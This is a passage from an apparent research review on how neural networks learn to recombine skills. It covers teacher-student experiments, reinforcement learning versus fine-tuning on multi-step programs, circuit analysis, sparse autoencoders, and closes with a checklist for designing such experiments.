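| One-step only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One-step and 100 random two-step | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% |
| One-step and 100 irreducible two-step | 17.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| One-step and 250 irreducible two-step | 29.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |

Larger models did better, but the data mattered more. The smallest model with 250 irreducible examples beat the largest with 100. The scores for the 4B and 32B models come from single runs, so the small gap between 4B and 8B could be chance.

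Ma and Anand also replaced irreducible examples with reducible ones, keeping the total at 100. The last column of the next table comes from a separate experiment in which the 8B model trained on the irreducible examples alone.

| Irreducible examples | Reducible examples | Score | Score without the reducible examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 18.3% | – |
| 90 | 10 | 14.7% | – |
| 75 | 25 | 13.4% | 15.1% |
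| 50 | 50 | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| 25 | 75 | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.9% | 0% |

The score fell steadily as the share of reducible examples rose. But the mixed sets did about as well as their irreducible examples alone, so the reducible examples seem to have been useless rather than harmful. They provide no practice in composition, so counting them overstates how much practice a set contains.

The zero scores after one-step training are harder to interpret because 35 of the 52 operations in the two-step programs never appeared in a one-step example. Models trained only on one step therefore lacked practice with many of the operations as well as with combining them. Unfamiliar operations can't fully explain the scores, however, because two-step training helped more when the outer operation was familiar from one-step examples (25.1%) than when it was not (13.2%). If two-step training had mainly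 taught new operations, it would probably have helped more with the unfamiliar ones.

Ma and Anand ran a looser test with ordinary language, using HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require facts from two passages. They tested models on questions that did require both. A model trained on 500 questions of this kind scored 0.791 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. A model trained on questions that were meant to require two passages but could be answered from one scored 0.752, about the same as a model trained on ordinary one-passage questions (0.733). The effect is much smaller than with programs, and Ma and Anand's method for sorting the questions was approximate.

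The models had at most 32 billion parameters, learned the programming language from a few hundred examples, and had step-by-step reasoning switched off in the main experiments. Their scores therefore do not establish the limits of current frontier systems.

### Rewarding single skills or whole tasks

Developers often follow a language model's fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. When Ma and Anand did this with a model that had learned only one-step programs, it still could not write two-step ones. For a model that had practised two-step programs, reinforcement learning raised the score by 2.1 points with 64 attempts per task, but the advantage was gone with 512 attempts. The model had come to write some correct programs more often, but had not gained new ones. Reinforcement learning did not help with three-step programs, where at most one attempt in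 2,048 earned a reward.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared rewards for single skills with rewards for whole tasks. Their teacher is a set of exact rules for updating data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-skill task, the model might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of a 4B Qwen3 model on single skills and another on composed tasks, then tested both on larger problems.

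Training on single skills improved those skills but helped little with composed tasks. It helped slightly when a task repeated one skill, and hardly at all when the model had to alternate between inserting and deleting. When a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge, accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Training on composed tasks improved performance on those tasks and usually on single skills too, although the branching tasks remained difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) had reported a similar gap in mathematics, where models that mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

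The comparison gives composed training an extra advantage. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the model given composed tasks was trained on more uses of a skill, because each of those tasks contains several.

He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the chance of failing a composed task:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-skill training tasks, and C grows as those tasks cover the situations that arise in composed tasks less well. With perfect coverage, C equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate can fail at most 20% of 20-step tasks. If the worst-covered situation is five times as common in the composed tasks as in single-skill training, C rises to 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. Branching tasks can create situations that never occur in single-skill training, where the bound does not apply. Errors do not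 build up in the other direction, from composed tasks to single skills. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, a model that solves composed tasks must usually get the first step right.

Composed training transferred less well when a new task needed an unfamiliar skill. He and colleagues trained models on search trees that store single numbers, then tested them on trees that store points in a plane, where the model has to split the points along one dimension at a time. The gain was small, and training directly on the new trees helped much more. Gains were also modest when the researchers rewrote familiar problems as stories about patients booking appointments or spaceships travelling between planets. Small students failed in a similar way when a module was missing from training, so the weaker transfer is not evidence against the model's ability to recombine skills it has.

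In a pilot study, He and colleagues found the same asymmetry when models had to call software tools. Some requests needed several independent calls, such as one weather lookup per city. These requests tested whether the model made every call, but not whether it could use one call's result in the next step.

### When rewards can teach composition

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* offers a theory of what reinforcement learning adds. It divides modules into skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing mechanisms, which choose the earlier results a skill uses. In standard worked solutions, a skill nearly always appears with the same routing, so a model can imitate the solutions without separating the two. Reinforcement learning makes the model try variations and rewards those that work.

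Suppose a model makes a particular choice, such as reusing an earlier result, in a share p of its attempts. It succeeds at a rate s₁ with this choice, s₀ without it and s overall. Among the rewarded attempts, the share with this choice is higher than p by

p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀) / s

If the model makes the choice in 10% of attempts (p) and succeeds in 50% of attempts with it and 10% without it, its overall success rate (s) is 14%. The choice appears in about 36% of rewarded attempts, so training on those attempts makes it more common. But if p is zero, no attempt contains the choice, so training can't reward it.

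The researchers tested the theory with 24 string-transformation functions and ten routing patterns. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to chains of three functions, then used reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three. On new chains of four, accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after training on single functions and 42.6% after training on chains of three. In another experiment, they left eight functions out of reinforcement learning. Adding them back individually helped little on longer chains, but adding chains that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy.

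These results fit the theory, but they measure only accuracy, so they do not show that the model had divided its worked solutions into separate modules.

The formula also helps explain why studies disagree about reinforcement learning. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Supervised training on composed examples raised accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50–61%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained two-part problems.

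Results have been better where models already had some success. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs and used them for reinforcement learning. A 4B model trained this way solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Both models could therefore solve many chains without practice on pairs, whereas Ma and Anand's model solved only about 2% of two-step tasks on a single attempt. Ma and Anand suggest that positive results on more familiar tasks may depend on abilities that models acquired in pretraining.

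### Skills that work alone but not together

A model can perform a skill perfectly on its own and still store it in a form that does not combine with other skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this with soft prompts, short blocks of learned numbers placed before a model's input. Each block taught one skill, such as shifting a row of digits or swapping neighbouring digits, while the model's weights stayed fixed. For example, shifting 26647378 to the left gives 66473782, and swapping each pair then gives 66747328.

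When the researchers put two separately trained blocks into one prompt, no model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy. When they instead applied the skills one at a time, giving the first answer back to the model with the second block, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

They then trained some blocks alongside fixed partner blocks. Typical accuracy with those partners was 98.0% on a 0.5B model and 95.3% on a 1.5B model. When they replaced the partners with other blocks that had learned the same operations, accuracy fell to 12.7% on the 0.5B model and 0.5% on the 1.5B model, although every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own. This resembles the mismatched hidden units in hypernetworks trained on disconnected tasks, but the cause may not be the same, since experiments inside the language models did not reveal a single mechanism behind the failures.

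However, the digit skills usually combined well with operations that the researchers had included in their training. The models had at most 7 billion parameters. Two separate calls succeeded, which suggests that writing down the intermediate result can avoid much of the problem.

### Reused circuits in a transformer

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) looked for internal parts that a 58-million-parameter transformer reused across tasks. They trained the transformer from scratch on ten string operations and their combinations instead of using a pretrained language model, so they knew exactly which operations it had seen.

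For each operation, they searched for a circuit, a small set of neurons that can do the task while every other neuron is held at its average activity. They first tested the method on transformers whose weights a compiler had produced from known programs, and it found every neuron in the planted circuits.

In the trained network, the circuit for repeating strings could also copy them, but the copy circuit could not perform the repeat task. Circuits that shared neurons did not always share a function. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols had 42% of their combined neurons in common, yet the reverse circuit solved only 1% of swap tasks.

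Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits. For the string ABC, "echo" gives ABCC, "repeat" gives ABCABC and "reverse" gives CBA.

| Neurons left active | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat circuit | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both circuits | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The merged circuit could echo, which neither circuit could do alone. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. But the merged circuit almost lost the ability to reverse, so unlike modules in a hyperteacher, the two parts did not keep their separate functions. The full network had also learned to echo during training, so merging the circuits recovered a familiar ability rather than a held-out combination.

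### Decodability in image models

Redhardt and colleagues looked for planted parts in four pretrained image generators. They wrote 27 families of prompts that combine familiar concepts, such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Each family has a fixed template and lists of options, so the researchers knew which concepts every image should contain. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified which of the listed concepts appeared in each image. An image counted as a success only if all the identified concepts matched the prompt.

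The researchers also trained linear classifiers to identify the concepts from each generator's hidden activations, and tested them on combinations of concepts left out of the classifiers' training. They used activations from later layers, or from a bottleneck in the middle of the network, because the generator itself has to pass the information to those points. Early layers would have made the task trivial because they receive the prompt almost directly.

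Prompt families with more decodable concepts generally had higher success rates. The table shows how well a straight-line fit explained the variation in these rates.

| Image generator | R² between decodability and success |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 medium | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion XL base 1.0 | 0.50 |

This resembles the pattern in small perceptrons, but it does not show that a clear internal code causes an image to be correct. Some concepts may be easier both to draw and to recognise, and roughly the same prompt families were indeed difficult for all four generators.

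The cause could also run the other way. The generators turn noise into a picture over many steps, and the classifiers used activations from several of these steps, including late ones. If a generator has drawn a panda correctly by a late step, a classifier can probably recognise the panda from the activations at that step. To test for a cause, researchers would have to change the internal code for one concept and see whether the picture changed to match.

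In language models, the link between internal representations and accuracy can be weak. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how clearly a 3B Llama 3 model represented the intermediate result of a two-step task. That clarity explained only about 10% of the variation in accuracy, so a model can evidently reach the right answer without a clearly readable intermediate result. This finding is compatible with that of Redhardt and colleagues, who looked for the concepts named in the prompt rather than for intermediate results.

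### Which combinations has a model already seen?

In the image test, only the classifiers had held-out combinations. Nobody knows which combinations the generators had seen in pretraining. Blue elephants or crocodiles made of ice, for example, may have been common in their training images or absent from them, so a correct picture could come from recombining concepts or from adapting a familiar image.

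Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a generator might be unable to combine two concepts, or one of them might have been too rare in its training data for it to learn. Without knowing a large model's pretraining data, researchers cannot check whether that data had compositional or connected support.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model themselves. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes image generators trained on a chosen share of all possible combinations, with every individual value, such as each colour, appearing in training. The number of different combinations mattered more than the total number of images. Generators trained on three-quarters of the combinations of colour and shape produced every held-out combination correctly. Redhardt and colleagues had found the same benefit from varied combinations in perceptrons,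 so this effect, at least, extends to another kind of network and task.

With pretrained models, researchers can instead choose tasks that the model cannot do at first, as Ma and Anand did. This shows that the model could not already solve the tasks, but it may still have seen the component operations in pretraining. The code for arc-dsl is public, and ordinary programs also rotate, mirror and crop grids. A model might have learned these operations and how to combine them, yet score zero because it cannot write them in an unfamiliar language. Improvement after fine-tuning could therefore come from an ability the model already had or from a new one.

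## Design choices that can make a result misleading

The experiments described so far differ in many ways besides their results. The table compares the main designs of eight of them.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Task information | Held out | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad and Solla | Soft committee machine | Soft committee machine | None, as there is only one task | New inputs only | Error; overlaps between units |
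| Schug and colleagues | Sum of weight matrices, each on or off | Hypernetworks, ANIL, MAML | 256 examples | 25% of combinations | Accuracy; linear decodability |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Sum of weight matrices with six strengths | Perceptrons, a transformer | A code, an instruction or examples | 12.5–99.9% of combinations | R²; linear decodability |
| *On the specialization of neural modules* | A rule for turns, plus memorised behaviours | Deep linear networks | Features, plus a position unique to each object | Five of eight objects | Whether the turns depend only on the features |
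| *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* | Sum of sine waves | Modular and non-modular networks | None, as every module is always in use | New inputs only | Error; angle to the teacher's directions |
| Lippl and Stachenfeld | A sum, a context rule or hidden types | Kernel models, image networks | The components, as part of the input | Up to 79% of pairs (sum) or 25% of inputs (context) | Accuracy; size of the answers |
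| Lake and Baroni | A new grammar in each episode | A small transformer | 14 worked examples | Every test grammar, though mostly new in vocabulary | Share of answers exactly right |
| Ma and Anand | Programs with one or two steps | Pretrained language models | Three pairs of grids | 500 new programs | Share solved within 64 attempts |

Researchers define success in different ways, so the same student can pass one test and fail another. In one version of Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task, memorisation leak shrinks the student's answers for new pairs to two-thirds of their correct size. Every answer has the right sign, and R² is 0.89. But if a researcher rounds the answers to whole numbers and counts exact matches, the student gets only 20 of the 64 new pairs right (31%).

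This may explain part of an apparent conflict about ordinary networks. A network trained on 16 balanced objects fails the strict standard of *On the specialization of neural modules*, although its turns for new objects are 80% of the right size. It would have an R² of 0.96 on the measure Redhardt and colleagues used, just above their threshold for success.

The choice of held-out combinations can also reverse a result, as it did for many kernel models on the context task. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity could explain why only some studies find that disentangled representations, which store each component separately, help networks recombine components.

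An average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. Ma and Anand found that success depended heavily on the outer operation of a two-step program. Their model solved 69% of test tasks when the outer operation was one that creates a grid and 68% when it was one that stretches a grid sideways, but it solved none when the outer operation was either of two that cut out part of a grid. A test with a different mix of operations could have given a very different average.

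### Random teachers can be easier than they look

Researchers often draw a teacher's weights at random, which prevents the student from guessing them. But random weights do not necessarily produce a complicated function. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured the complexity of networks that had received no training at all. They drew random weights, calculated the network's output on a regular grid of inputs and split the resulting pattern into waves of different frequencies. If f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k, the complexity is

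Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

A pattern with nine-tenths of its strength at frequency 1 and one-tenth at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9. If the two waves are equally strong, the complexity is 5.5. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and the other on how well a standard algorithm compresses the outputs, gave similar rankings.

Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations computed much more complex functions when they had more layers or larger weights. Doubling a ReLU unit's weights and bias only doubles its output, whereas larger weights turn a tanh unit's gentle slope into a sudden step. Width had no effect on complexity. Connections that skip a layer lowered it, and multiplying internal signals together raised it.

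Results from Teney and colleagues, who did not study teachers, suggest that a random ReLU teacher mostly produces simple tasks. A ReLU student also tends towards simple functions, so this match may make learning unusually easy. The recombination test still has value, because even simple modules can combine in a great many ways, but success with them may not extend to more intricate modules.

The match between teacher and student also makes success harder to explain. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that good results at scale show a preference for simple solutions. Teney and colleagues argue that such a preference can come from the network's components, independently of gradient descent. Researchers could test whether the components are responsible by changing the student's activation function while keeping the teacher and training method the same.

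A hyperteacher can also be easy because its modules interact only weakly. Suppose that a ReLU unit's weighted sums under two modules, a and b, are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero. With both modules on, the unit outputs ReLU(a + b). A student that just adds the separate outputs gives ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), which is correct when a and b have the same sign, and this happens half the time. Its R² is about 0.73, or 0.81 if it also corrects its average output. Redhardt and colleagues' threshold of 0.95 is well above this, but a score of 0.7 on such a teacher would not show that a student had combined the modules correctly.

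The remedy is to measure the teacher's complexity and repeat the experiment with other activation functions and weight sizes. Using a network with no preference for any frequency would not help. Teney and colleagues built one, and found that its random functions looked like white noise and that it was practically useless as a learner.

Complexity also depends on what a researcher measures. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as random ReLU networks become infinitely deep, their features distinguish only complete combinations of components, so a readout trained on them works like a look-up table. This is compatible with the simple functions that Teney and colleagues found, because Lippl and Stachenfeld's measure leaves out the part of the features that is the same for all inputs. But a very deep random network would be a poor fixed-feature baseline, because it would fail on new combinations in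 almost any task and make any other student look impressive.

### Random inputs leave out the structure of real data

In the classic experiments, each input number is random and independent of the others. In real data, the numbers are often related. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, usually have similar colours. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but researchers estimate that about 14 coordinates can describe how the images vary. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 numbers each, and the estimate for them is 35 coordinates.

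Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, built this property into a teacher-student experiment. In their hidden manifold model, the data come from three steps:

1. Draw a short list c of D random coordinates.
2. Turn it into a longer input x of N numbers, using x = f(cF/√D). F is a fixed table of features, and the nonlinear function f acts on each number separately.
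3. Let the teacher calculate the answer from c.

The student receives x and the answer but not c. Its weights therefore cannot be compared directly with the teacher's, because each teacher unit has D weights and each student unit has N. To calculate an overlap, the researchers must first multiply the student's weights by F to convert them to the hidden coordinates.

Much of the classic theory still holds after this change. When N and D are large, the weighted sums inside both networks still follow a joint normal distribution, so a small set of averages can describe learning. Hidden units still specialise, and the error grows with the number of hidden coordinates. Students also learned simple functions before complex ones, as they did on real images.

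Other results do depend on the inputs. Worschech and Rosenow (2025), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, used inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, as real data do. In their model, the variance in direction l is proportional to

1 / l^(1+β)

With β = 1, the tenth direction has one-hundredth of the variance of the first. In soft committee machines with two hidden units, increasing the number of different variances from one to 64 shortened and eventually eliminated the long plateau that Saad and Solla had described. But it also slowed the last phase of learning, where the error fell as a power of training time instead of exponentially.

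For linear networks with small learning rates, Worschech and Rosenow derive that the error over a long stretch of training is proportional to t^(−β/(1+β)), where t is the training time. They estimate that β is about 0.3 for the image dataset CIFAR-5m. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes more than 20,000 times as much training. Learning times from experiments with independent inputs are therefore a poor guide to those on natural data, and a plateau in one setting need not occur in the other.

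Neither study tests held-out combinations, but structured inputs would affect such tests too. Schug and colleagues' theorem assumes that the inputs cover the whole input space. If the second input number always equals the first, weights of (2, 3) and (4, 1) produce the same output for every input, so the data cannot distinguish them. A researcher who compared all the weights would record a failure to identify the module, even though the data did not determine its weights. The comparison should cover only directions in which the inputs vary.

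In hyperteacher experiments, the choice of modules is also independent of the inputs, whereas in natural data the two are often correlated. For example, requests for a translation rarely come with a table of numbers. A student could learn to recognise a module from the kind of input that usually accompanies it, then fail when the pairing is unusual. Researchers can test for this by correlating modules with inputs during training and breaking the correlation in the test. They can also have the teacher label real images, which makes the inputs more natural while keeping the modules known.

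### Scores for recovered parts depend on the matching rule

To judge whether a student has found the teacher's parts, a researcher has to match the student's parts to the teacher's, allowing for differences in order, sign and scale that leave the output unchanged. The conclusion can depend on how the match scores are summarised. Schug and colleagues report the score of the worst-matched teacher unit, while *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* reports an average. If 15 of 16 units match perfectly and the last scores 0.2, the worst score is 0.2 but the average is 0.95.

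Alignment scores can also be high by chance, especially in low dimensions. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.64 in a plane, compared with about 0.08 in 100 dimensions. Larger students also tend to score higher by chance, because each teacher unit can be paired with the best of many student units. An untrained student of the same size is a suitable baseline. Chance matching cannot explain why Schug and colleagues found poorer alignment in very large students, because it would have raised those students' scores.

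When nobody knows a network's parts, researchers often search for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a list of learned features. Its training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, so that only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each learned feature corresponds to something the original network represents, but a natural network has no known set of correct features to check this against.

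In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) planted the features themselves, so they knew which ones a sparse autoencoder should find. They used two sets of two features, like two shapes and two colours, and each example contained one feature from each set. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the colours at opposite ends of the other. The autoencoders usually learned the four diagonals, which represent pairs such as "red circle", instead of the individual shapes and colours.

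The penalty helps explain why. The table compares the penalty for the planted features with the penalty for the merged pairs, assuming both reconstruct the activations perfectly and all feature directions have length 1.

| Example | Penalty with planted features | Penalty with merged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour, both at strength 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Shape at strength 1, colour at strength 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
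| Shape alone at strength 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Merging has a lower penalty when the shape and colour have similar strengths. If both strengths vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1.00 for planted features and 0.94 for merged pairs. The autoencoders learned merged pairs in this case and, to the researchers' surprise, learned them even more cleanly than when the two strengths were always equal.

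The researchers then made 75% of the examples contain a single feature. More autoencoders found the planted features, but many still did not. By the same calculation, the planted features should now incur the lower penalty (0.63 against 0.77), so the penalty alone probably does not explain the remaining failures. Adding a second penalty, on similar feature directions, did not help.

This test is unusually hard because it has as many pairs as features. Two sets of five would have ten features but 25 pairs, so each pair would be rarer, and Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the true features when pairs are rare enough. Their result still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features.

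Similar evidence comes from larger networks. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Shi, Li and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder may split one of the network's features into several.

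A low score for linear decodability may mean that the student stores its modules in a form that a linear map cannot fully recover. Suppose a network stores two features, p and q, in one number, h = p − q. Both are positive when present, and they rarely occur together. ReLU(h) then recovers p almost perfectly, and ReLU(−h) does the same for q. But if the features are independent and equally variable, the best linear map from h explains only half the variance of each.

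Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature. The lowest claim is that the feature is present in the activations, which is all that high decodability shows. The highest is an explanation of the network's computation. To support claims near the top, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. With a planted teacher, they can also calculate what that effect should be.

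### Planted structure that the network bypasses

Some researchers plant a known circuit in the network itself to test whether their tools find it. They write a simple program, assign each of its steps to a part of the network, and train the network to follow this plan. In interchange intervention training, they also copy activations from one input to another. Suppose the program adds three numbers, starting with the first two, and the inputs are (2, 3, 4) and (5, 1, 7). While the network processes the first input, the researchers replace the activations that should hold 2 + 3 with those from the second input, which should hold 5 + 1. If the network follows the plan, it now outputs 6 + 4 = 10, and training rewards this answer.

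The swap tests only whether the assigned part has the right influence, not whether other parts also contribute. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained in this way could use parts outside the planned circuit. A tool that correctly detected these parts would then score lower because they are not in the planned circuit.

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict interchange intervention training, adds a third goal. They replace the activations of a part that the program does not use and train the network to give the same answer. Evan Anders, in a 2024 write-up of work with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, suspected that a network could meet this goal and still use such parts. If training changes only one of them at a time, two could both copy a step of the circuit, and a later layer could ignore whichever copy had changed. Anders therefore changed each of these parts with probability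 one half, so that any two change together in a quarter of cases. The write-up does not show that networks had used copies in this way.

The networks had to pass three checks, each with a goal of 100% accuracy: giving correct answers on normal inputs, giving the program's answers after swaps in the circuit, and keeping the same answers after swaps elsewhere. Anders also wanted several circuits to share neurons that respond to unrelated things, but did not have time to check whether such neurons had formed. A compiler avoids this uncertainty by writing the circuit directly into the weights. Mondorf and colleagues checked their search method on transformers made this way. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a tool that works on them may fail on ordinary networks.

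A student can fit the data without learning the teacher's structure if the data permit a shortcut. Ma and Anand filtered their two-step programs for this reason, but a shorter program could still explain about 6% of the examples in their cleanest training set. These shortcuts make little difference to their comparison because the other training sets had many more. But researchers should measure how many shortcuts remain after filtering instead of assuming there are none.

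### The circularity objection

An experiment with a teacher made of reusable parts can show what a student does if the world has reusable parts, but not whether the world has them. This limitation is most serious when the student's design matches the teacher's. Schug and colleagues acknowledge that they built the teacher so that a hypernetwork could express its rule efficiently. If someone plants modules in the teacher, gives one student slots for modules and then reports that this student performs best, the result may reflect the choice of teacher more than how networks learn.

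Redhardt and colleagues require that a short rule generate all the tasks, which narrows the test further. Natural language has many exceptions, such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning does not follow from its words. Students that do well when the teacher is perfectly regular may struggle with a mixture of rules and exceptions, or may need to treat the two differently.

Defenders of these experiments can reply that a compositional teacher does not guarantee a successful student. Hypernetworks and perceptrons both did worse when the training tasks fell into separate groups, and the teacher's structure cannot explain the difference because it stayed the same. The grids that Ma and Anand chose to rule out shortcuts made a large difference only when the training programs needed two steps. Controlled comparisons like these test the learner and its data, and a plausible prediction about either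 can turn out to be wrong.

Experiments with planted structure can support conditional claims, such as "if tasks share modules, linking them in training helps", but they do not show how often natural tasks meet the condition. Schug and colleagues' grid worlds remove the match between student and teacher, but their preferences and goals are still compositional by design. Researchers can go further by varying how regular the teacher is. *On the specialization of neural modules* planted memorised behaviours alongside a rule, and Cheng and Lippl added an exception to an ordered list. A series of teachers with more and more exceptions would show how much irregularity a student can tolerate, though researchers would need to estimate the irregularity of real data separately.

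### A checklist for a new experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether perceptrons need training tasks that link all the modules, or whether they just need enough tasks. The teacher is a ReLU hyperteacher with 12 modules, and each task uses one or two of them, which gives 12 single modules and 66 pairs.

1. Write down the claim and what would refute it. Here, the claim is that students with linked tasks will reach an R² of 0.95 on new pairs, while students with separate groups of tasks will not. Similar scores for both would count against it.
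2. Make training sets that differ in only one respect. Divide the modules into two groups of six. Both training sets contain all the single modules and 24 pairs, with each module in four pairs. In the separate set, every pair stays within a group. In the linked set, 18 pairs stay within a group and six cross between groups. Test on the 30 crossing pairs that appear in neither set, and use several strengths for each module.
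3. Look for shortcuts. Calculate the R² that a student would get by adding the answers for single modules, and train a fixed-feature baseline at several depths. If either comes close to 0.95, the task is too easy.
4. Measure the complexity of the teacher's functions. Repeat the main comparison with a tanh teacher and larger weights.
5. Repeat it with structured inputs, for example 64 numbers generated from eight hidden coordinates.
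6. Decide what the student will know about the task. Give it the task code in one version and only examples in another. Leave out any label that is unique to a combination. With a pretrained student, whose earlier training is unknown, also test its ability before training begins.
7. Use six of the 30 test pairs to choose the learning rate and other settings, and report results on the remaining 24. Train students of several sizes from at least five random starts, and set the rule for discarding failed runs in advance.
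8. Report R², the share of answers within a fixed margin of error, and the score for each pair.
9. Look for the modules inside the student. Report the average and worst match, next to the same scores for an untrained student. Then change the student's internal code for one module and check that the answers change as the teacher's would, while tasks without that module stay the same.
10. Replace some training pairs with unrelated functions, and find out how many exceptions it takes before performance on the regular pairs drops.

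The table shows how the researcher might interpret some possible results.

| R² on new pairs | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Linked 0.97, separate 0.73 | The links matter. The lower score is about what a student would get by adding answers across groups. |
| Linked 0.97, separate 0.96 | The claim is wrong for these students, which found the right teacher without the links. |
| Linked 0.73, separate 0.73 | Both students may be adding answers instead of weights. More tasks or a larger student might change this. |
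| Linked 0.97, fixed features 0.96 | The test is too easy to show that the student learned the modules. |
| Linked 0.97, but modules match no better than in an untrained student | The student may use another method, or the matching rule may miss an equivalent set of modules. Changing the internal code can help to decide. |
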